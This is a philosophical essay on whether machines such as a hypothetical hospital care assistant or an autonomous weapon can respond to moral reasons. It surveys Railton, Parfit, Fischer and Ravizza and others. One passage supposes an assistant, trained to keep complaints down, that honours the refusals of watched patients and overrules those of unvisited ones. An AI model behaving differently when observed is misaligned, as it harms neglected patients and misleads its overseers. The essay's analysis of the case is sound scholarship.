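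The main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores phone calls alleging child mistreatment. The score predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved in the case in the long term. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides, and needs to know when to rely on the score. If a morally perfect person produced the scores instead, the screener could not tell from her goodness whether a particular score was accurate. Her goodness would not make the scores more accurate either, because accuracy depends on knowing what predicts mistreatment, and an amoral agent could know that just as well.

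Dorsch and Deroy do think moral trust is useful when someone has no record to rely on. You might let your partner cut your hair although he has never cut anyone's, because you know he will be careful for your sake. They think a properly trained tool doesn't need such trust, because it already has a record, and that nobody should use a tool on tasks it hasn't been trained for. This is sound advice, but a hospital will find it hard to follow because it can't choose which patients arrive.

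They adapt Goldman's idea of reliability, which covers counterfactual as well as actual situations, to the performance of tasks, and call the result consistent competence. Unexplained variation counts against it. Some users of the screening tool thought it was unreliable because they got a different score when they reran it on what seemed to be the same information.

Dorsch and Deroy argue that a system must monitor itself to remain competent when conditions change. It has to take its own decisions as input, compare them with an internal model of its performance, evaluate the result, and use the evaluation to correct the model. Psychologists call a similar ability in people and animals procedural metacognition, so Dorsch and Deroy call such machines "quasi-metacognitive". Self-monitoring seems too strong a condition for all reliability, since a good mercury thermometer is reliable without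 monitoring itself, but it is a more plausible condition for a system whose task keeps changing. Self-monitoring also lets a system report its confidence, which is useful because a screener should treat a score of 18 out of 20 very differently if the system is 80 per cent confident in it than if it is 20 per cent confident. Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on a system.

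One measure they propose is less suitable than they suggest. The F1-score combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the care assistant judges that 50 patients lack the capacity to decide, and 40 of them do. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8. If 80 patients on the ward lacked capacity, its recall is 40/80, or 0.5, and its F1-score is about 0.62. But the F1-score describes the whole group, so it is the same for the lucid woman as for the delirious man. A doctor deciding whether to rely on one judgement needs a probability for that patient. Dorsch and Deroy also mention such probabilities, which would help the doctor more, provided that the system is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent.

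### Right decisions without full moral agency

Dorsch and Deroy defend tools that advise people, but the care assistant makes decisions. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines, have long argued that a system could make such decisions well without being a moral agent in the full sense. Wendell Wallach, who helped found the field, ranks technologies by their autonomy and ethical sensitivity. In Yale Scientific's account of his scheme, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace.

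*From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* distinguishes two stages beyond simple safety. In a simple system with operational morality, the designers may foresee every option and program a response to each. Once a system meets more situations than they can foresee, it needs functional morality, the capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations itself. Wallach and Colin Allen developed this idea, and Graff (2024) uses it to define a "functionally moral system", which is not a full moral agent and might lack intentions or sentience, but does the right thing reliably enough in a certain range of situations. To exclude luck, Graff requires signs that the system's choices come from reliable capacities, though he allows that these could be capacities for processing information, without moral understanding. He doubts that systems in the foreseeable future could be functionally moral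 outside restricted domains.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, go further and count some artificial systems as moral agents. Such a system must respond to its surroundings, and it must be able to change its state without a stimulus and change the rules by which it does so. It doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility for what it does. They call this "mind-less morality". They consider an agent morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on what an observer can measure, and evil if any action violates it. Graff's definition is closer to what a hospital needs. The threshold test is stricter than ethical reliability, because a single wrong decision would make the care assistant evil, but it is also more lenient, because a system could respect the threshold every time by luck.

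### What the care assistant's designers supply

On this view, the care assistant must track each patient's capacity, medical risk and likely distress. A system that learned as Railton proposes might also pick up features that nobody listed, such as a son answering every question for his mother. The assistant does not need to understand what it is like to fear dying, or why people should control what happens to their own bodies.

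The designers do have to understand such things, because they decide which mistakes are worse. Suppose they think it is three times as bad to overrule a patient who has capacity as to leave untreated one who lacks it. If *p* is the probability that a patient lacks capacity, the expected badness of overruling her is 3(1 − *p*), and that of letting her refusal stand is *p*. The system should overrule her only if *p* is above 0.75. If the designers thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. The system can estimate *p* and do the arithmetic, but the ratio is a moral judgement, and no amount of accuracy about patients would produce it. The designers might also have the system call a doctor whenever *p* is close to the threshold.

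In the interview, Railton discusses a similar case in which an elderly person asks a care system not to report a worrying vital sign. He hopes the system would consider whether withholding the report was in her best interests, instead of just adopting her preference. But a lucid person's wish for privacy may matter even when secrecy is bad for her, so someone has to decide whether her interests are the only relevant feature.

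### Who holds the standard

The main objection is that Railton's definition refers to *relevant* features and *appropriate* responses, and both words are normative. Two automated care assistants could be equally reliable at detecting the features they respond to, but one might accept a patient's refusal of a drug when the patient understands the choice, while the other accepts it when the hospital is short of the drug. Anyone who calls only the first system ethically sensitive has already made a judgement about reasons.

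Defenders of feature-tracking can accept this and reply that the machine need not make the judgement itself. A guide dog will refuse an order to cross in front of a car. Its trainers know why it should, and the owner is safe even if the dog doesn't. Designers and evaluators can likewise set the standard for the care assistant, which only has to meet it. Researchers already test language models in much this way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most evaluations check whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen cases.

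This is a good reply to the charge that the machine itself must recognise reasons, but the hospital as a whole still depends on normative reasons, because people must respond to them when they choose what the system tracks and what counts as success. If those people are wrong, the system may be reliably wrong, and its agreement with its evaluators will not reveal the error. Railton himself rejects settling ethics by sampling opinion, since average opinion two or three centuries ago was very different and people have since found good grounds to criticise it. The standard is therefore what is actually permissible, and the evaluators' judgements are fallible evidence of that.

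The reply also suits Dorsch and Deroy better than Railton. Their tools can learn from known right answers, and a person can disregard the tools' advice. Railton wants machines that can question the goals people give them, as the children question the teacher. A care assistant could do a little of this with a fixed standard, such as refusing an order that would cause more harm than its designers allow. But if it could also find fault with the designers' view of which harms matter, it would be helping to set the standard as well as meeting it. Railton would welcome that, but then the people around the machine would no longer be the only ones responding to reasons.

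## The case that responding to reasons is itself a causal and modal capacity

A care assistant that could find fault with its designers' standard would seem to be responding to reasons. Naturalists about reasons-responsiveness think that much simpler systems may already do so, because responding to reasons is itself a causal and modal capacity. If they are right, it is a mistake to contrast a machine that responds to reasons with one that only tracks causes and possibilities. They can argue for their view by explaining what reasons are or what responding is, and one can accept either explanation without the other.

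### Reasons as evidence

Michael Smith rejects Parfit's view that nobody can explain reasons in other terms, and he begins with reasons for belief. Hume, as Smith interprets him, thought that a fact is a reason to believe something only if the fact entails it. This is too strict, since a fever and a cloudy chest X-ray would then give a doctor no reason to believe her patient had pneumonia. But Hume's view does explain reasons for belief in other terms, and Smith thinks a looser version could succeed, in which a reason to believe something is evidence that it is true. The full account would draw on theories of perception, statistics and probability, and Smith admits he is not sure of the details.

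Parfit could concede this and still hold that reasons for wanting and acting are irreducible. Smith replies that the concept of a reason would then be a ragbag, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. He concludes that all reasons reduce to reasons for belief. But someone who is sure that reasons for acting are irreducible, and who also wants a unified concept of a reason, can infer instead that reasons for belief are irreducible too and that evidence is itself a normative notion.

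Smith uses an idea of Judith Thomson's to get from belief to action. Many states of mind have correctness conditions. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. Other states, such as dizziness, can't be correct or incorrect. A reason for a state that has a correctness condition is evidence that the condition holds. So a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable, and a reason to do something is evidence that doing it is desirable.

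Smith proposes that something is desirable, very roughly, if we would want it were we fully informed and rational. Defining "desirable" as "what we have reason to want" would make his analysis circular. On his account, a fully rational person has the capacity to believe for reasons and the capacity to realise her desires, and the two never conflict. In most people they sometimes do, as when wishful thinking lets a desire distort a belief. Smith argues that to remove all such conflict, a person would have to want, for its own sake, not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, and to help herself and others have them. Agony undermines the capacities, so on his view any fully rational person would want to avoid it. Smith thinks Parfit overlooked such implications when he claimed that theories like Smith's leave people free to care about anything, and so cannot criticise someone who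 doesn't mind future agony.

Coherence may not require anyone to care about other people's capacities. A careful thief might reason clearly and get what he wants for years without caring what his victims are able to do. Even if coherence requires it, the two desires conflict in the hospital case. Overruling the lucid woman would interfere with her capacities, but if she dies she will have none. Smith does not rank the two desires.

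His analysis would still make it fairly easy for a machine to respond to reasons. The woman's clear answers are evidence that she understands her choice, and her understanding is evidence that letting her refusal stand is desirable. A system that weighed such evidence well and acted on the result would be responding to reasons. But the analysis may make responding to reasons too easy. Suppose the senior nurse, who is nearly always right, thinks the refusal should stand. The nurse's opinion is good evidence that letting it stand is desirable, so on this analysis it is a reason in the same sense as the woman's understanding. Yet the opinion seems only to indicate that there is a reason. A system that only copied the nurse would count as responding to reasons, which is hard to accept.

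### One property, two concepts

Railton thinks a normative concept and a natural concept can have different meanings and still pick out the same property. His naturalism therefore does not depend on analysing the concept of a reason, just as nobody discovered that water is H₂O by reflecting on what "water" means. The property of being right, for example, might be the property of minimising suffering. If so, a machine that detected which acts minimise suffering would be detecting which acts are right.

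Parfit's main argument against this is the triviality objection. Suppose that being right and minimising suffering are one property. Then to say they are the same is only to say that minimising suffering is minimising suffering, which nobody disputes. But philosophers do dispute whether acts are right exactly when they minimise suffering, and anyone who settled the question would have learned something important. Parfit concluded that there must be two properties. Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, describes a similar argument against philosophers who derive reasons from desires. If "what we have most reason to do" just means "what would best fulfil our informed desires", then the claim that we have most reason to fulfil those desires is a concealed tautology.

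The usual reply is that heat is molecular kinetic energy, and that this was worth discovering although it concerns a single property. Parfit agreed, because the discovery relates that property to others, such as causing certain sensations or melting things. By contrast, he thought that the identity of rightness with minimising suffering would tell us only that there is no separate property of rightness to look for. A naturalist can answer that it would also relate minimising suffering to other things, such as what we would choose after long reflection and what we feel guilty about failing to do. Parfit could respond that these are psychological facts, and that the normative information is still missing. The two sides are then disagreeing about what counts as normative information, which is close to their original disagreement. The objection therefore shows that Railton's view is unattractive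 to anyone who already shares Parfit's idea of normativity, but it doesn't refute the view.

In the third volume of *On What Matters*, published in 2017, Parfit wrote that he had misunderstood Railton and that they had resolved their main disagreements. They used the distinction between coarse and finer senses of "property" that Parfit also applied to the only even prime number. Railton could say that rightness is a natural property in the coarse sense, and Parfit could say that it is a different property in the finer sense, in which different concepts pick out different properties. Railton's version was that each concept has a job description and one property can meet several. He thought that he and Parfit now spoke different dialects of the same language.

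Railton and Parfit do agree, but only in part. Both accept that the natural facts settle the normative ones, so two acts could not differ in rightness without some natural difference. But Railton gave up little, because properties in the finer sense mark differences between concepts and add nothing to nature. Parfit continued to believe in irreducibly normative truths.

So both philosophers can accept that a machine could detect rightness in the coarse sense. But a machine without the normative concept cannot consider whether minimising suffering really makes acts right.

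### Responding as a pattern across possible situations

The other argument for the naturalist's conclusion explains what it is to respond to reasons, without trying to explain reasons themselves. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this kind in 1998. They wanted to know when people are morally responsible for what they do, but engineers can use their definition of responsiveness without deciding whether a machine is responsible for anything.

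Fischer and Ravizza consider the mechanism behind an act, meaning the kind of process that actually produced it, such as ordinary deliberation. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out their definition clause by clause. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if it meets two conditions:

- It is regularly receptive. In a range of possible situations where the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently, the agent recognises that reason. Some of the reasons are moral ones, and the situations form an understandable pattern.
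- It is at least weakly reactive. In at least one such situation, the agent recognises the sufficient reason and acts differently because of it.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50, and you would have seen that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was. Your recognition of reasons then follows no understandable pattern, so the mechanism fails the first condition. The second condition requires only one situation because Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism able to react to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any.

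Moderate responsiveness differs from modal safety, although both concern possible situations. A modally safe mechanism gives correct results in nearly all *similar* situations, whereas a moderately responsive one recognises reasons across a wide range of situations, some very unlike the actual one, but might hardly ever act on them. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe a depressed woman who knows she has promised to collect a friend from the airport but has trouble getting off the couch and doesn't go. She would get up if her flat caught fire or if someone offered her a million dollars to leave, so her deliberation is weakly reactive. A hospital would need far more than this from a care assistant. Michael McKenna has proposed a somewhat stronger condition that requires a reaction in more than one situation. Coates and Swenson suggest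 that reactivity comes in degrees, depending on how different things would have to be before the agent acted otherwise. A care assistant that changed its decision only once a patient was unconscious would be weakly reactive but of little use. A more reactive and more useful one would change its decision once she could no longer say what the drug was for.

The case of the lucid woman with pneumonia illustrates the test. Suppose she has signed a form refusing the antibiotic, and two systems accept her refusal. One bases this on what she understands and wants, the other on the signature. In the table, each system's mechanism stays fixed while one detail of the case changes at a time.

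| What is different | Responsive system | System that goes by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| She is delirious and signs without understanding the form | Has the staff treat her | Lets the refusal stand |
| She thinks the antibiotic is a sedative | Has a doctor correct the mistake and ask her again | Lets the refusal stand |
| An hour later she changes her mind and asks for the drug | Has the staff give it to her | Lets the refusal stand |
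| She refuses clearly, but her wrist is broken and she cannot sign | Lets the refusal stand | Has the staff treat her |
| The form is on yellow paper instead of white | Lets the refusal stand | Lets the refusal stand |

The signature is a proxy that usually accompanies an informed refusal, so the two systems agree on most nights. A hospital that tested them only on cases like the last one could run thousands of tests without learning which system responded to reasons. Each of the first three changes gives the systems sufficient reason to act differently, but the second system does not respond to it. In the fourth case, the second system changes its decision even though the reasons are the same.

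### Blind spots

A mechanism can pass Fischer and Ravizza's test and still fail to respond to the reason that matters. Todd and Tognazzini imagine that Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours. They think it would be unfair to blame him for slapping you. But if his pattern of recognition is understandable, he meets Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and is responsible on their theory. If the pattern is not understandable, he is excused on their theory even when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason not to slap her.

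One possible repair is to insist that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible for people, since it would be very odd to see why you should keep a promise to Jim but not one to Jill. But the problem would return if Tony were blind to pain in general while recognising every other kind of reason. Todd and Tognazzini also consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present.

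A hospital should adopt this last requirement. The assumption about types is risky for machines, because a system that learns from examples may well pick up a blind spot that would be bizarre in a person. For example, a care assistant might respond to every patient's understanding except when the patient speaks through an interpreter. It would look responsive on average across the ward, but it could not respond to the understanding of a patient with an interpreter, which is what she needs it to do. Reasons-responsiveness is therefore better understood as a relation between a system and a particular reason than as a general quality of the system.

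### Where the causes come in

Carolina Sartorio objects that a capacity defined by possible situations is irrelevant to what actually happened. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) discusses her example of two men who shoot their enemies out of revenge. Frank would not have fired if he had learned that his enemy had five children to support, while Insensitive Frank would have fired anyway. Neither man learns anything of the kind, so the same sorts of motives seem to produce both shootings in the same way. Sartorio answers that the absence of dependent children was among the causes of Frank's act but not of Insensitive Frank's. But far too many absences might then count as causes. If you stay at home for the weekend, for example, one cause might be that no intruders drove you out.

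The paper instead draws on David Lewis's idea that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Learning that Frank was responsive tells us something about the process that led him to shoot. This is easier to see in a machine. Suppose two care assistants both let the lucid woman's refusal stand, but one first checked for confusion and found none, while the other has no such check. The check that ran tonight explains why the first assistant would have overruled a confused patient.

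Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, take a similar view of capacities in general. A vase is fragile because of how it would behave if someone dropped it, but its molecular structure makes it behave that way. They also distinguish a capacity's strength (how probable the behaviour is in given conditions) from its robustness (how wide a range of conditions produces it). A dog that always sits for its master and never for anyone else has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit. The care assistant with the blind spot for interpreted patients also has a disposition that is strong but not very robust.

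Some naturalists think that no more is needed. Kadri Vihvelin holds that our ability to choose on the basis of reasons differs only in complexity from the capacities of thermostats, cars and computers. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer side with Gilbert Ryle, who thought that skills are special because a skilled agent is still learning and each performance changes the next. A chess program with fixed rules will keep losing to the same strategy, so they class its ability as a disposition like fragility. Systems that learn by trial and error come closer to having abilities in the way animals and people do, although important differences remain.

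Vihvelin's view seems better for judging a single decision. Engineers could stop a care assistant from learning after its training without changing how it would treat any patient tonight. Kasirzadeh and McGeer themselves allow that an exact physical copy of a skilled creature would have the same abilities, even though it had never practised. Learning matters more over years, as the ward's drugs and patients change.

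### Acting for a reason as exercising a competence

An agent can have the capacity to respond to a reason and still do what the reason favours by accident. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. Realising that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Similarly, suppose the care assistant detects the woman's understanding, and this triggers a log entry so long that it crashes the program. If the hospital lets refusals stand whenever the program crashes, her understanding will have caused the right outcome, but only by way of the crash.

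Susanne Mantel's solution is that to act for a normative reason is to exercise a competence. Mantel (2013), in *Acting for reasons, apt action, and knowledge*, compares this with Ernest Sosa's view that a belief is knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. Likewise, she thinks, an agent acts for a normative reason if the act accords with that reason because of the agent's competence at acting in accordance with reasons. In a later book she divides the competence into three parts: representing the facts that are reasons, being moved by these representations to do what the reasons favour, and carrying out the act. The crashing care assistant exercises only the first of these.

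On Errol Lord's related account, responding to a reason is exercising knowledge of how to respond to it. Way's *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?* summarises Lord's view as holding that rationality consists in responding correctly to the reasons one possesses, and that those reasons also determine what one ought to do. A blood result that is still in the laboratory is not a reason the care assistant possesses, so a system that decides well without it is responding to real reasons, not merely apparent ones. This helps with the difficulty Kiesewetter found in Parfit, at least where the information is incomplete and not false.

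*Determined by Reasons*, a review of Mantel's book of the same name, questions how much her account explains. Someone might act for a certain kind of reason only once, without having a standing disposition to do so. And a competence to do what reasons favour may be too similar to acting for a reason to explain much about it, just as the ability to sing well explains little about good singing. The second criticism has less force for a machine, because engineers can examine the three parts of the competence separately and repair the one that fails.

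Luck poses a harder problem. In *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, Cunningham considers a version of the competence view on which the agent's disposition only has to be modally safe. Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help. John is a masochist who is enjoying himself, so she has no reason to help him. But another housemate, Tom, hears her coming and shoots John with a pellet gun as a joke, so that he does need help. Tom plays such jokes all the time and would have done the same in any similar situation. Daisy's disposition is therefore modally safe, but her act still fits the reason only by luck.

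Cunningham replies that people exercise their knowledge of how to do something only when they succeed, so a pianist who botches a fugue is not exercising her knowledge of how to play it. This rules out exercising the knowledge and failing, but it does not explain why Daisy fails to exercise hers, since after Tom's shot her response is the correct one. Heering (2020) offers a more promising idea in *Actual Control*. He argues that an act is a response to a reason if the reason explains the act in the right way, and he rejects the view that responding is a matter of what happens across possible situations. In Daisy's case, John needs help only because she decided to help him, so her decision explains his need and not the other way round.

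If Heering is right, the modal half of the naturalist's account is less important than the causal half. The table's variations would still be good evidence that the patient's understanding explains the care assistant's decisions, but they would not constitute responding to reasons. Naturalists would also have to say what "in the right way" means without relying on the idea of a reason, and it isn't clear that either Mantel's competences or Heering's explanations allow them to do that.

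### What a non-naturalist can accept

A follower of Parfit can accept all of this. Fischer and Ravizza's definition mentions sufficient reasons, and Mantel's mentions what reasons favour, but neither reduces these notions to anything natural. So a follower of Parfit can reject Smith's and Railton's accounts of reasons and still agree that responding to reasons is a causal and modal capacity, which a machine could have. She also has a motive to agree, because she needs to explain how anyone responds to truths that have no effects. Chappell's suggestion that our psychology disposes us to believe the right things is already close to a competence account.

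She can still argue that *recognising* a sufficient reason, as Fischer and Ravizza require, means believing that it is a reason. A system without normative concepts would then fail their first condition, however well its decisions vary with the facts. But such a system can pass if recognising a reason only requires the agent's assessment to change in the right way when the reasons change. Their definition allows either reading, so naturalists cannot use it to prove that the belief is unnecessary. They have to rely on examples such as the child with the blanket, who seems to respond to her brother's distress without thinking of it as a reason.

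The disagreement about what reasons are would make little difference to how a hospital tests a care assistant. Smith, Railton and Parfit's follower could all use the variations in the table, and if they agreed about what the staff should do in each case, they would give the system the same marks. They might differ over how to decide what the staff should do. Suppose the hospital asked patients who had recovered from delirium whether they were glad the staff had overruled them. Smith thinks that what is desirable is determined by what the patients would want if they were fully informed and rational, so the interviews bear directly on the question. Parfit's follower could also learn from them. But she could still think the staff had a reason not to hold patients down and inject them, even if every patient, fully informed and reasoning coherently, was indifferent to it.

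## The case that right conduct without reasons is not ethical conduct

Some philosophers would deny that the care assistant was acting ethically even if it passed every test a hospital could devise, because it might not be acting for the reasons that made its decisions right. They argue mainly from examples of people who are reliable without good reasons for what they believe or do.

### Norman and the shopkeeper

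BonJour argues that the clairvoyant Norman is irresponsible, because from Norman's own point of view his belief about the President's whereabouts is only a hunch, and he shouldn't hold it. Norman could be perfectly accurate and still deserve this criticism. Even if he could not sensibly rely on his own hunches, a security officer who had secretly tested him for years could sensibly rely on them to find the President.

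Epistemologists often pair Norman with Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several recent reliabilist replies to the two cases fail. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks BonJour's own argument does not seriously challenge his opponents, because it relies on a questionable idea of responsible belief. But both sides agree that Norman's beliefs are accurate.

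The best-known example about action is the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He charges everyone the same price, so even a child can safely buy from him, but he does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth.

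Moral worth is not just a high degree of reliability. Suppose inspectors watch every shop in the country and always will, so that cheating is never profitable. The shopkeeper is now very reliable, but Kant would give him no more credit than before. Without the inspectors, customers have a practical interest in his motive, since it determines what he will do when the incentives change. He would overcharge a stranger who was leaving town that night if nobody would ever find out. A care assistant that engineers had trained to keep complaints down would have a similar weakness. It might respect the refusals of patients with watchful families and overrule those whom nobody visits.

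### Google Morals

Most people see nothing wrong with relying on a phone for directions. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that is equally dependable about moral questions. Gary wants to do the right thing but distrusts his own judgement, so he looks up every moral question and does what the app recommends. Howell thinks there is something wrong with Gary, though not with what he does. People who cannot work out the answer themselves often ought to defer to someone who can, and a sociopath ought to defer a great deal.

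Howell rejects the diagnosis that Gary acts for the wrong reason, namely that the app told him to. He imagines that Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, whereas Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell is right that Gary could be like Sally. But moral worth requires an agent to do right because of what *makes* the act right, and Sally may have no idea what makes lying wrong. If so, Gary could be like Sally and still not act for the right reasons, because he wouldn't be acting on what makes his act right.

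Another suggestion is that Gary lacks moral understanding. Alison Hills thinks that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. Howell agrees that people who defer often lack these abilities, but he doubts that this is the main problem. His character Urkel has mastered moral theory and can explain anything, but he has no moral intuitions and must look up his starting points, such as whether unnecessary pain is bad. Urkel seems worse off than Ursula, who has no theories and explains herself badly but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

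Howell concludes that beliefs like Gary's are a problem because they are isolated from the rest of his character. You can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, someone can learn from an app that suffering is bad without minding when people suffer. In a virtuous person, beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, but Gary's borrowed beliefs may not be connected to his feelings and motives.

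It isn't obvious whether the care assistant is more like Gary or Ursula. A system that looked up each case in a table of its designers' verdicts would be very like Gary. A system that had learned from thousands of cases might have well-connected dispositions, as Ursula does, and might be just as bad at explaining them. But Ursula also has feelings, so Howell could admire such a machine's consistency and still deny that it was virtuous.

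### The parrot's report

Ursula may be inarticulate, but she understands what she says. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that the philosopher Robert Brandom often introduces his account of mind and language with a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" when it sees something red. Brandom asks how the parrot differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

Brandom takes his answer from Wilfrid Sellars. The person and the parrot can both pick out red things, but only the person has the concept of red, because only she can use her report in giving and asking for reasons. She knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and she would withdraw her report if she learned that the lamp had a red bulb. According to Brandom, the parrot's responses, like a thermostat's, can mean something to us but not to the one producing them.

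Suppose the care assistant displays "lacks capacity" beside a patient's name. If this is only a dependable response to certain readings, the assistant is like the parrot. To have the concept, it would also have to draw inferences. For example, it would have to treat the patient's refusal as not settling the matter, plan to ask her again if she recovered, and withdraw the judgement if it learned that she had not been wearing her hearing aid.

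None of this requires the assistant to feel anything. Sellars was interested in sapience, the capacity to understand. Brandom explains that, for Sellars's purposes, it made no essential difference whether something that merely responds to its surroundings is a sentient animal or an artefact. So the parrot is a poor argument against machines in general. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) points out that some existing AI systems can use concepts accurately, including moral ones. Semler thinks having a concept may take more, such as being able to combine it freely with others. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A machine could meet this requirement too.

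### The soldier with bad motives

The most direct argument that a machine's reasons matter, even when its choices are correct, concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to such weapons. One is that nobody can write morality down as rules for a machine to follow. The other allows that a weapon might attack all and only the people whom a just and well-informed soldier would attack. It has roughly this form:

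1. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration as a reason. This requires an attitude such as believing that the consideration counts in favour of the act, or finding that it keeps coming to mind.
2. Autonomous weapons can have no such attitudes, so they cannot act for the right reasons.
3. Anyone who decides to take a life ought to do so for the right reasons.
4. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to having autonomous weapons make these decisions, even if they never choose the wrong target.

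A story about a racist soldier supports the third premise. The soldier hates people of a certain ethnicity and longs to kill them. When his country fights a just war against an enemy of that ethnicity, he enlists. He obeys every order and kills only legitimate targets, but acts out of hatred. Most people would prefer the army to send someone else, even if that person would kill the same enemies.

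A weapon doesn't hate anyone, so Purves and colleagues also consider a sociopathic soldier, who is equally obedient but entirely unmoved by moral considerations. They think an army would also have a reason not to send him. They acknowledge that real armies contain some sociopaths but see an important difference between foreseeing that a few will get in and deploying large numbers as a matter of policy.

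These stories may be less persuasive than they seem. We are supposed to imagine that both soldiers will always obey the rules, but it is hard to see how a commander could know this. The racist might break them when nobody was watching, which is a good reason to keep him at home. Some of our discomfort may therefore come from doubts about his reliability that we are supposed to ignore. Any discomfort that remains once we set those doubts aside supports the third premise.

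Semler gives grounds for doubting the second premise. On the most popular theories of belief, an agent believes something if it has the right internal representations, if its states have the right causes and effects, or if its behaviour fits the right pattern. Experience is not among these conditions. If a machine could have beliefs and desires in this sense, it could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. But Gary also wants to do what is right, so a machine with only this general desire might deserve some credit and still lack whatever Howell thinks Gary lacks.

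Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies instead that autonomous weapons should be compared with the soldiers an army actually has. These soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but they may not. Young thinks it is morally better to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons.

Whether Young is right depends on how bad it is to kill for a bad reason compared with killing for no reason of one's own. Suppose that nine soldiers in ten act for good reasons and the tenth acts out of hatred. Count a good motive as +1, no motive as 0 and hatred as −*h*. If the scores are added, ten soldiers score 9 − *h* and ten machines score 0, so the machines score higher only if *h* is more than 9. Someone who thinks that good motives cannot make up for hatred will agree with Young whatever the proportions. But if the story of the sociopath is convincing,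 having no moral motive is itself bad, and the machines should score less than 0.

Purves and colleagues accepted that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if autonomous weapons made many fewer mistakes than human soldiers. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Skerker. The three observe that critics have found it hard to explain why it should matter morally whether a person or a machine kills a soldier.

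Lives also depend on the care assistant's decisions, so a similar objection applies to it. But if it wrongly overruled fewer patients than tired night staff do, the same concession would apply, and the hospital might be right to use it.

### Adam's app

Robert Sparrow bases his argument on the nature of ethics and says little about how machines work. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he describes a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. With enough treatment, the father will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well that night.

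Most readers will think that Adam has been shallow, but nobody would say this of Brian, who uses an app to calculate the compound interest on a mortgage, or of Charles, who trusts a good garage to repair his car. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he took the best advice available. Sparrow thinks Adam could not console himself like this, because any remorse he felt would be for his own decision, not the app's. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that mathematical and mechanical problems are the same for everyone, whereas an ethical dilemma belongs to a particular person. The force of ethical advice also depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow concludes that engineers could build only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

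Part of Adam's fault is that he thinks so little. He would seem much less foolish if he had treated the app as one opinion among several and then struggled with the choice. Sparrow agrees that people should sometimes seek moral advice. His argument also fits Adam's decision better than decisions on a hospital ward. Adam has to decide as a son, but a judgment about whether a patient understands her choice should not depend on which nurse is on duty. If two nurses judged differently because their lives had gone differently, the hospital would want to know which of them was mistaken.

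The argument about remorse is stronger. A doctor who lets the care assistant overrule patients has made her own decision and cannot pass responsibility for it to the machine. But that point concerns who must answer for the assistant's mistakes, not how many it will make.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that such a creature could not be a moral agent. It would give to charity, keep promises and occasionally betray its friends, but never feel sympathy or guilt. In her view, algorithms resemble zombies in the relevant way.

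Véliz imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She thinks the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like and does not want to relieve them. A moral agent's reasons are things that matter to that agent, and Véliz holds that nothing can matter to a machine that feels nothing. Its values would only be items on a list, perhaps with a number beside each.

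Semler accepts that a machine without experience would lack first-hand knowledge of pain, but denies that it would need it. When you see that someone else is in pain, you don't usually feel the pain yourself. You know that the person wants it to stop and that causing it is bad, and from this you can work out what you ought to do. A doctor born without the ability to feel pain could know these things too.

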